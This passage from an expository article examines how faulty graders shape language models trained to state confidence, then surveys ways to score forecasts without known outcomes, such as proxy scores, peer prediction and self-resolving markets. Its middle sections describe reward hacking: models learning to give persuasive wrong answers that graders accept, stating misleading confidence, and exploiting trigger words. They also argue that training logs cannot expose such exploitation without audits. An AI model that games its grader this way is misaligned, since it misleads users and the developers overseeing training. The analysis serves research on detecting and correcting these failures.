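| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, the pattern the formula predicts. The effect varied a lot between datasets. It made almost no difference on one set of mathematics problems and reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

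Tan and colleagues prove a test for such rewards. The rule must be proper, and at a confidence close to 0, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The reward that Damani and colleagues used just passes, because both answers earn 0 there. With the doubled penalty, the reward fails, because a right answer earns −1 while a wrong one still earns 0.

### What a persuasive wrong answer earns

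These proofs assume that an answer is marked right only when it is correct. In training, the model earns the point whenever the grader accepts its answer, whether or not it is correct. If the grader accepts the answer with probability m and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is m² − (q − m)². The model maximizes this reward by giving the answer the grader is most likely to accept and stating m as its confidence.

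Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways. Answer A is plain and has a 60% chance of being right. Answer B has a 30% chance of being right, but it comes with an explanation that tends to make the grader mark it correct.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the grader accepts it | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Best confidence to state | 58% | 70% |
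| Best expected reward from a perfect grader | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Best expected reward from this grader | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The model gets the highest average reward by giving answer B and stating 70% confidence. That confidence is perfectly calibrated to the grader, which accepts 70% of such answers, but only 30% of them are right. A reward based only on the grader's verdict would also favor B, but the confidence term also trains the model to state a misleading 70% for an answer that is usually wrong. A user who trusts only answers with stated confidence above 65% would then keep B and discard A.

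Random grading errors could not have caused this. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would accept A 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) and B only 34% of the time. Random errors bring the acceptance probabilities closer together but keep them in order, as long as J is positive. To accept B 70% of the time, the grader has to accept about 61% of wrong answers of that kind. Correcting for the average error rates makes the problem worse, because it raises the recorded 0.70 to (0.70 − 0.10)/0.8, or 0.75.

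Calibration tests that use the same grader as training don't reveal the effect of its mistakes. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact match with the reference text, so a right answer in different words counted as wrong. Their calibration error of 0.03 therefore measures how well the model's confidence predicted an exact match. Exact-match grades probably differ little from actual correctness for short factual answers, but a model judge's grades could differ a lot for long ones.

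### Which way graders err

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of automated graders used in training. They conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it.

When programs that compare an answer with a reference make mistakes, they mostly reject right answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they reject between 7% and 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. Of 226,000 answers that such programs had rejected, 38.5% were correct, usually written in a different notation, format or language from the reference. Error rates also depend on settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same set of rewritten correct answers.

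Software tests mostly err the other way, accepting wrong programs because they try only some inputs. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by a factor of 80, measured success rates fell by up to 19–29%. On a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repairs, an automated attacker succeeded 28.5% of the time in finding a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. However, when language models wrote new tests to close such gaps, 62% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

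Language models used as judges also tend to accept too many answers. The table lists some error rates from the survey. The last column shows the result of applying the formula for random errors to an answer with a 50% chance of being right.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted (e0) | Right answers rejected (e1) | J | Best confidence to state at a real chance of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 45% |
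| Language-model judge, same mathematics benchmark | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 59% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 31% |
| Weak judge applying medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 | 52% |
| Weak judge applying science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 | 58% |

A panel of stronger models supplied the reference verdicts in the last two rows, so the real error rates could differ from those listed. The third row shows that a model-based grader can also be too strict.

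A judge's average error rate understates the errors a model in training might find. Some judges approve replies that contain no answer. In one set of tests, the average rate of this error ranged from 6% for OpenAI's o1 to 81% for Llama-3-70B, and larger judges did not reliably make it less often. Error rates also depend on the question and on the model being graded. A judge without reference answers rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. As the graded model became stronger, the share of wrong answers that such a judge caught fell from 68% to 17%.

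Uneven rejection of right answers would distort the model's stated confidence even if the model never learned to exploit it. If a grader rejected half of the right answers to hard questions and accepted no wrong ones, the model would get its best expected score on those questions by stating half its actual probability of being right, as with the news agency that missed half of all resignation offers.

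### Random errors mostly slow learning

The effect of random grading errors on a model's answers is fairly well understood. A right answer earns 1 − e1 on average and a wrong one earns e0, so the difference is J = 1 − e1 − e0. AlphaBet's training subtracted the average reward of several attempts at the same question, which cancels everything except this difference.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a model of learning. Let b be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer. Under the usual training method, b changes at the rate

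−η · (J/σ) · b² · (1 − b)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the recorded rewards. If J is positive, b falls toward zero. If J is 0, b has no tendency to rise or fall, and if J is negative, the model learns to be wrong. When half the attempts are right, a grader that errs 25% of the time in each direction has a J of 0.5 and makes learning half as fast as a perfect one. False rejections also slow the final stage. With a perfect grader, b eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time, but with any false rejections it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. Halving the remaining errors then requires doubling the total training time instead of extending it by about 41%.

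In experiments on Python programming, models improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative, as the theory predicts. The theory is less reliable at predicting the size of the effect. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, final accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. In theory, all three should eventually reach the same level, but real training stops long before that.

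In other experiments in the survey, some models tolerated many reward errors and others did not. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the apparent tolerance may be partly a property of those models.

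All these results concern answers. When a model is trained to state its confidence, the same random errors would affect what it learns as well as how fast it learns. If the grader errs 20% of the time in each direction, a model that learns to answer every question correctly still gets its best expected score by stating 80% confidence, and longer training would only make it more consistently underconfident. Khan and Misri's classifiers were underconfident, as this predicts, but they were not language models stating their confidence in words.

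### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Some grading errors depend on features of the answer that the model controls. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately introduced such errors into a perfect checker, then used it to train two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They used the original checker to track the models' true accuracy throughout training.

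| Fault in the checker | Effect on real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalled below the normal level |
| Accepts anything that contains a certain harmless word | Stalled below the normal level |
| Accepts anything that contains a word linked to a bad method | Fell to almost zero |

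When the checker wrongly rejected a format, the model stopped using that format and kept learning. False acceptances did more harm because they rewarded wrong answers, which the model could then repeat. Within about 50 training steps, the checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost 100% of wrong answers. J was then close to 0, so nearly every attempt earned the same reward and the model had nothing left to learn from.

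The two words had different effects because the models learned the style of answer in which each word usually appears, rather than simply inserting the word. One word appeared in ordinary, mostly correct working, and Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 64.3%. The other appeared in answers with made-up calculation results, and accuracy ended at 0.6%. With a faultless checker, accuracy reached 85.6%.

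The outcome depended on how often the model happened to produce the trigger early in training and how much extra reward the trigger earned. When the checker rewarded one of the trigger words only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. A checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made strictly more mistakes, caused only a plateau.

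Graders in ordinary use can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs became a single empty phrase that the judge accepted. With a different judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed. In training on medical questions with a weak judge, the answers failed to meet 39% of the newly credited criteria at first and 65% later. Other flaws were harmless. Leaky programming tests raised one model's measured training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed its accuracy on new problems, and the model did not exploit the leaks more over 800 steps.

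More accurate graders help, though less than one might expect from their accuracy. Replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate model improved the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. Retraining judges on inputs known to fool them cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse those false acceptances had caused. But a new search found other inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Methods that adjust training updates for known error rates work when the errors are random, but they failed when the wrong reference answers matched the model's own typical mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied.

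### What is known about stated confidence

There is less direct evidence on how faulty graders affect the confidence a model learns to state. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors may affect a model's confidence, but their experiments don't measure this. The prediction that a model will state the grader's acceptance rate as its confidence rests mainly on the mathematics of the reward and on evidence that models learn to give answers the grader accepts.

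Tests of confidence measures often report the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that grading errors unrelated to the confidence measure pull this figure toward 0.5 without favoring any method. Errors related to the measure can favor some methods over others.

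Santilli and colleagues found that graders' mistakes were related to some confidence measures through answer length. Graders that count overlapping words tend to mark long answers as wrong, and some confidence measures automatically give long answers less confidence, so these measures looked better than they were. Answer length alone, used as a confidence measure, did well under the word-counting graders but came last under model judges, which agreed better with people. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend model judges, though they warn that a judge's mistakes may be related to a confidence measure that uses the same model.

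Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, found that grading errors hurt the most informative confidence measures most. They asked people to judge four models' answers to factual questions, used those judgments to rank seven confidence measures, and repeated the ranking with automated judges. For one model, Llama 8B, stated confidence ranked first of the seven on a set of trivia questions based on the human judgments. Its average rank was 2.3 with the most accurate automated judges and 4.4 with the least accurate. Of 67 published papers on confidence measures, 61 used automated judges, and only 14 of those compared their verdicts with people's.

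Training a model with a confidence reward could create the relationship that Santilli and colleagues warn of, because the model would be most confident where the grader is most likely to accept its answer, including where the grader is wrong to accept it. Testing the model with the same grader would make its confidence look more informative than it is. A different grader would help only if it didn't make the same mistakes.

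### Why training records cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that training logs alone are not enough for a developer to detect exploitation. They consider a fixed grader that gives a reward of 1 or 0 and accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones. The developer has complete records, including every question, answer and verdict and the model's parameters at each step, but no information about correctness except the grader's verdicts.

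The model receives the same rewards and learns in the same way whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so a check that flags 90% of the runs with accepted errors must also flag 90% of the runs without them.

A developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong still can't tell which ones. For any accepted answer and any method of classifying it, there is a scenario consistent with the grader's verdicts in which the method is wrong at least half the time. The developer also can't reliably train the model to avoid these errors. If the right and wrong answers among those the grader accepts were swapped, the verdicts would stay the same, but an adjustment that had reduced errors would now reduce right answers.

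Monitoring can still help when it adds information about correctness that the grader didn't supply, such as when a person reads the answers and notices nonsense. The proofs apply to signals such as rising rewards or unusual updates when nobody has an independent reason to connect them with mistakes.

Moya and colleagues also work out when the problem grows. Accepted errors get the same reward as right answers, so the more common they are, the more strongly training reinforces them. Their growth also depends on what they have in common with right answers. If moving from rejected answers toward right ones also favors the accepted errors, their share grows faster, and if it disfavors them, their share can shrink. In a simple simulation, errors initially made up 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted answers. Accuracy rose at 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%, while the reward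 rose in all three cases.

### Correcting training with audits

A simple way to use an audit is to make the model less likely to repeat the errors found. In a simulation, this at first made right answers less common too, because they often resemble the errors.

Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the adjustment that would change how fast the grader's acceptance rate grows. Because the grader accepts every right answer, its acceptance rate is the rate of right answers plus that of accepted errors. An adjustment that makes accepted errors less common without changing this total must make right answers more common by the same amount.

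The guarantee holds only if the audits are correct and cover all the accepted errors that the model still produces, and if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the grader's pull toward errors. If the correction stays that strong throughout training, the share of errors falls exponentially toward a limit, and a stronger correction lowers that limit. The guarantee also assumes that the grader never rejects a right answer, which rule-based checkers do most often. If the grader does reject some, the model might stop giving those answers, and total accuracy could fall even as accepted errors become rarer.

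A test of the method used a language model with 500 million parameters, which had to replace sequences of digits according to a set of rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each question also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong, so a model could earn the reward by copying it. Before the main training, the model learned from examples that were 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers that the grader accepted and 40% answers that it rejected.

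| Training | Answers accepted by the grader | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With audits of every accepted answer | | 97.2% |
| With audits of a random quarter of accepted answers | | 95.2% |

When the model was trained on the grader's reward alone, the grader accepted almost all of its answers, even though almost all were wrong. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers worked nearly as well as auditing all of them, although it did not meet the condition of complete coverage. This was an easy case for audits because one simple shortcut accounted for the errors and a program could check every answer perfectly. A judge grading long essays would make more varied mistakes, and people might disagree about what counts as a mistake.

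The experiment concerned answers only, but audits could also correct stated confidence. In the earlier example, suppose audits replace the grader's verdict on a randomly chosen fraction a of answers. The chance of a favorable verdict becomes 0.58 + 0.02a for answer A and 0.70 − 0.40a for answer B. Once a exceeds about 0.29, the model scores higher on average with A, and its best stated confidence is then about 59%, close to the real 60%. If only a quarter of answers were audited, the model would still choose B and state 60%, twice the real probability.

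The inverse-probability weighting used for spot checks can make honesty optimal at a lower audit rate. The reward for the grader's verdict replaces the upfront charge, and an audit adds the true reward minus that reward, divided by the probability of an audit. At a 5% audit rate, an audit that finds the grader accepted a wrong answer stated with 70% confidence changes the reward by (−0.49 − 0.91)/0.05, or −28 points. The average reward is the same as a perfect grader would give, so the model does best to give answer A and state 60%. But most training batches would contain few of these large penalties, and the standard training method divides rewards by their spread, which would distort them again.

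## Scoring against a substitute for the outcome

Spot checks and audits work only if someone can eventually establish the truth. Nobody can observe how many deaths a policy would have prevented in a country that never adopted it, and most people who forecast events in 2100 will die before the outcomes are known. A scorer can still grade these forecasts against a substitute, such as a related event, a later forecast by the crowd or the reports of other forecasters.

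### When a stand-in keeps honesty optimal

Let Z be the stand-in, a number between 0 and 1 that the forecaster's report q does not affect. Let m be the value the forecaster expects Z to have on average, and v its variance. The expected Brier losses against the stand-in and against the true outcome y are

E[(q − Z)²] = (q − m)² + v

E[(q − y)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

If m equals p, the two losses differ only by the constant v − p(1 − p), so the honest report is still the only best one. Otherwise, the best report is m. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) call a stand-in unbiased when its average equals the true probability, and prove that the Brier score remains strictly proper if and only if the stand-in is unbiased. For example, if a forecaster believes 0.7 and expects the crowd to say 0.6 or 0.8 with equal chances, reporting 0.7 is best even though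 the stand-in never equals 0.7.

The same idea works for any proper rule S if the scorer treats Z as a probability and assigns the score Z · S(q, 1) + (1 − Z) · S(q, 0). The average of this score equals the ordinary expected score when m equals p.

The forecaster's best report depends on the average value they expect the substitute to have, given everything they know. Suppose a member of a forecasting site has seen evidence that puts an event at 0.6, but expects the crowd, which hasn't seen it, to say 0.35 next week. Scoring against next week's crowd makes 0.35 the best report, so the site loses the information it most needed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of a game that pays two players for labeling a picture the same way, in which a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type just "lynx".

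Scoring against a related event has a similar drawback. If a site asks about fusion power in 2100 but scores forecasts by whether a company reaches some milestone by 2030, forecasters do best by reporting the probability of the milestone. A scorer who knew how often the milestone is reached under each outcome could apply the surrogate correction for grading errors, but these rates are rarely known for one-off events.

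Choice-matching uses the milestone indirectly. Each person gives a view on 2100 and a forecast for 2030, and earns a mix of their own score on the milestone and the average score of those who gave the same view on 2100. A fusion skeptic should then state that view honestly if they expect other skeptics to forecast the milestone most accurately. The link between the two questions has to be obvious to everyone. Lehmann describes a study in Warsaw that paired willingness to pay for solar panels with donations to reforestation. Only 54% of respondents thought the two were positively related, and up to 25% thought they were negatively related.

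### Grading forecasters against the crowd

Witkowski and colleagues scored forecasters against the crowd's own forecasts instead of the outcome. They averaged the forecasts on each question and squared the odds of that average, which turns 0.7 into about 0.84, because averages of many forecasts tend to be too close to 0.5. Their data covered 426 forecasters, 98 questions and 5,728 forecasts from the first week of each question in the third year of the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They found that when the number of questions was small, these instant scores were competitive with scores based on true outcomes at predicting who would be accurate on other questions.

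A likely reason is that outcomes are noisy. Suppose one forecaster reports the true probability of 0.7 on many questions and another reports 0.6. The first has an expected Brier loss 0.01 lower. That gap takes about 336 questions to reach two standard errors when forecasts are scored against true outcomes, but only 16 when they are scored against a crowd forecast that is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8. However, adding questions doesn't remove a bias in the crowd. If its forecasts averaged 0.62, the worse forecaster would still be expected to score better.

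A score can also combine the two methods, using true outcomes for resolved questions and crowd forecasts for the rest. According to Lehmann, Atanasov and colleagues found in 2023 that this mixture predicted forecasters' eventual accuracy better than their past record alone, though the advantage shrank as questions resolved. The crowd-based scores were barely informative in one of the study's two tournaments and very informative in the other.

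These comparisons used existing forecasts, so they don't show how people behave when a stand-in determines their pay. Lehmann describes a more direct test from 2021. Ezra Karger and others randomly assigned 1,284 people to one of three payment schemes for ten forecasting tasks. One group could earn the most by predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, people with outstanding tournament records. Its forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people with no incentive for accuracy, and slightly but not significantly less accurate than those of people scored on outcomes. The setup favored this method because participants could reasonably expect superforecasters to know more than they did. An expert paid to match a less informed group would have had more reason to hold back what they knew.

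### Scores based on agreement with peers

*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) compares five scores that need no outcomes. Two of them, proxy scoring and surrogate scoring, estimate a proper score. Proxy scoring measures the distance from a combined forecast, as above. Surrogate scoring draws a yes or no at random, with the average forecast of a person's peers as the probability of yes. It then scores the person against the draw with the surrogate correction, using error rates estimated from the pattern of forecasts across questions.

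The other three reward a forecaster whose answers are related to those of a randomly chosen peer. Suppose two people both say yes on 30% of the questions they share and both say no on 50%. They disagree on the remaining 20%, with each person saying yes on half of those. Each says yes 40% of the time overall, so if their answers were unrelated, both would say yes 16% of the time and both would say no 36%.

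- Correlated agreement adds up the excess matches, here 0.14 for yes and 0.14 for no.
- Determinant mutual information multiplies the two matching shares and subtracts the product of the two mismatching shares, which gives 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.14. It does this for two separate sets of questions and multiplies the results.
- The peer truth serum divides each matching share by how common that answer is among peers, so a match on a rare answer earns more.

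Under the first two, a pair who say yes to everything earn zero, because their answers match no more often than unrelated ones would.

In theory, these scores reflect accuracy if the questions are independent and similar in kind, and if people's information about a question is related only through its true answer. Wang and colleagues tested them on 14 datasets, with 50 to 122 questions and 20 to 3,086 forecasters each. For every question, they averaged the forecasts of the people with the best peer scores, keeping about a tenth of the forecasters but never fewer than ten. The Brier loss averaged 0.111 to 0.115, depending on the score, compared with 0.145 for a plain average of everyone. (These figures are half of the published ones, which use Brier's doubled scale.) The five scores did not differ significantly.

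On two datasets, all five selections did worse than the plain average. Peer scores can't distinguish shared knowledge from a shared mistake, so a group that shares a false belief looks well informed. Nobody in these datasets was trying to raise a peer score, so the results provide little evidence about using peer scores to pay people.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which the last forecast replaces the outcome.

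1. The market opens with a starting probability, and forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has a private clue, sees every earlier report and reports once.
2. After each report, a random draw ends the market with a small probability. At 1%, a market averages 100 reports.
3. The last forecaster's report, r, becomes the reference.
4. The last k forecasters, including the very last, receive a flat fee.
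5. Everyone else earns or loses money according to how much they improved on the report before theirs. A forecaster who changed the probability from q₀ to q receives

r · ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Someone who raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 0.17 if the market ends at 0.8 and loses 0.17 if it ends at 0.4.

If later forecasters are honest, the last one knows everything an earlier forecaster knew, and more. The earlier forecaster can't expect the extra information to raise or lower the probability on average, because they would already have adjusted their own belief. They therefore expect the last forecaster's probability, r, to equal their own on average, which makes r an unbiased substitute for the outcome.

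But a forecaster can also influence r, because later forecasters learn from the report. Suppose each clue is right 70% of the time, the market probability is 0.70 and the next forecaster's clue points to yes. The honest report is 0.845. The forecaster could instead pretend the clue pointed to no and report 0.50, which moves the probability further. If the last forecaster believed this and had no clue of their own, the lie would earn 0.087, compared with 0.057 on average for honesty. If the last forecaster has even one clue, the lie earns only 0.040 on average, because that clue will probably move r back toward yes.

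The last k forecasters therefore get a flat fee, which ensures that at least k independent clues arrive after every scored report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the possible influence of a lie shrinks exponentially with k, and that a large enough k makes honesty strictly best. By their formula, six later clues are enough in this example. Finely graded clues require more, because they make small lies believable. If two clues can differ by as little as 0.1 in log-odds and the rarest has a 10% chance of appearing, the formula gives 119, even if each forecaster's information is about as useful overall as in the example.

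The proof depends on five assumptions about the forecasters and what they know.

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Everyone is risk-neutral, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and knows that the others do too | Caution, carelessness or doubts about the others |
| Everyone starts from the same probabilities for the outcome and the clues | Forecasters who disagree about how the world works |
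| Different clues lead to different beliefs, so a report reveals the clue behind it | Rounded or vague reports |
| Clues are independent once the true answer is fixed | Two forecasters who read the same false story |
| Every clue carries some minimum of information, and none is close to decisive | Uninformed traders, or an insider who knows the answer |

Even then, honesty is only an equilibrium, so it may not be a forecaster's best choice if the others are dishonest. Under an ordinary proper scoring rule, honesty is best whatever the others do, because the outcome doesn't depend on them. Here, someone who expects the last forecaster to say 0.5 regardless of the evidence should also say 0.5. Lehmann notes that no scheme without verification can avoid this dependence, since the reward always comes from other people's reports. An operator with k trusted forecasters could place them at the end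 of the market to give everyone before them a reason to be honest.

### When the crowd grades itself

Forecasters could agree to ignore their clues. If they all repeat the starting probability, no forecast scores better than another, and every scored payment is zero. Anyone who alone moved from 0.5 to 0.7 would expect to lose about 0.09, so the agreement can hold. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this outcome less plausible because honest reporting pays more. But in a market that starts at 0.5, forecasters earn exactly as much if they all swap yes and no as if they all report honestly. The operator would then see a final probability of 0.8 when the forecasters believe it is 0.2.

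People sometimes coordinate on false reports that pay more than the truth. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers soon did this while repeatedly playing a simple game that paid them for matching each other's reports. Workers on a flat wage reported more honestly. Coordination was unusually easy because the game had only two possible reports and many rounds. Telling the truth took no effort, which favored the flat wage.

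Lehmann also objects that, as in a bubble, nothing outside a self-resolving market anchors its price. Traders buy because they expect the closing price to be high, whatever the reason. Two experiments with related designs that paid according to a market's own prices leave the matter open. In a 2020 trial by Ahlstrom-Vij, such markets were as accurate as ordinary ones at estimating the share of black balls in an urn, but few participants passed the comprehension check, so participants may not have noticed the difference. In a 2012 study by Slamka and colleagues with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes/no questions. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves call empirical tests the most important next step.

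Della Penna argues mathematically against paying a growing crowd according to its own shared conclusion. In the example, the answer depends on two yes/no facts. For each fact, k advisers have independent information that is right with probability p, and a shared record combines the majority views on the two facts. If an adviser's pay depends only on that record and the true answer, a single report affects it only when the other k − 1 advisers on the same fact are evenly split. Honest reporting therefore can't raise an adviser's expected pay by more than the chance of a tie times the range of possible pay. That chance shrinks exponentially as k grows.

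The suggested reply is to exclude each adviser's own report from the verdict that determines their pay. The adviser instead earns a point for agreeing with the majority of the others on the same fact. If μ is the chance that this majority is right, an honest report earns (2p − 1)(2μ − 1) more on average than a reversed one. This difference approaches 2p − 1 in a large crowd. The table assumes that p is 0.7 and that pay ranges from 0 to 1.

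| Advisers per fact | Most that honesty can add, paid on the shared record | What honesty adds, paid on the others' majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 51 | 0.0014 | 0.40 |
| 101 | 0.00001 | 0.40 |

The exponential result doesn't apply directly to the market that Srinivasan and colleagues designed. Their payment also depends on the forecaster's own report, so honesty can matter even when the report barely moves the final price. Forecasters who arrive late still face a milder version of the problem. A forecaster with a clue that is right 70% of the time earns 0.082 on average when the market price is 0.5, but only 0.002 when the price is 0.99 and the clue points to yes.

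Leaving out an adviser's own report also doesn't prevent coordination. In a large crowd, an honest adviser matches the others' majority 70% of the time, but if everyone always says yes, they all match every time. The correlation scores that Wang and colleagues tested remove the reward for always saying yes, but they need many similar questions.

### Interim scores and a market settled on its own prices

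ForecastBench gives AI systems provisional scores on questions that are still open. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) initially score a forecast on a question from a prediction market or forecasting site by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day. When the question resolves, the ordinary Brier loss replaces this score. The justification is that crowd forecasts move toward the truth as the resolution date approaches.

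Suppose the crowd says 0.30, a system with better evidence says 0.10, and the crowd doesn't move before the question resolves no. The system's provisional loss is 0.04 and its final loss is 0.01. A system that copied the crowd would have had a provisional loss of 0 and a final loss of 0.09. The final scores reward the better forecast, but a developer who wants a high ranking this month has a reason to copy, much as impatient forecasters favor whichever answer pays sooner. How much this matters depends on how many questions are still open. In spring 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, only a fraction had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts.)

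Copying the market price is a strong strategy even on resolved questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's organizers also ran their own models with and without a slightly older market price in the prompt. On an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, the models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Submitting that price unchanged would have scored 70.9. A provisional score based on closeness to the crowd's forecast therefore can't distinguish a system that forecasts well from one that repeats what it was shown.

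Forsell and colleagues asked psychologists to trade on which studies would replicate in a large project called Many Labs 2. They intended to pay the traders according to the replication results, but the replications took far longer than planned, so they paid according to the market's own closing prices instead. No trader objected, and the market's prices correctly predicted 75% of the results. Lehmann points out that this provides no evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders believed while they were trading that their pay would depend on the replications.
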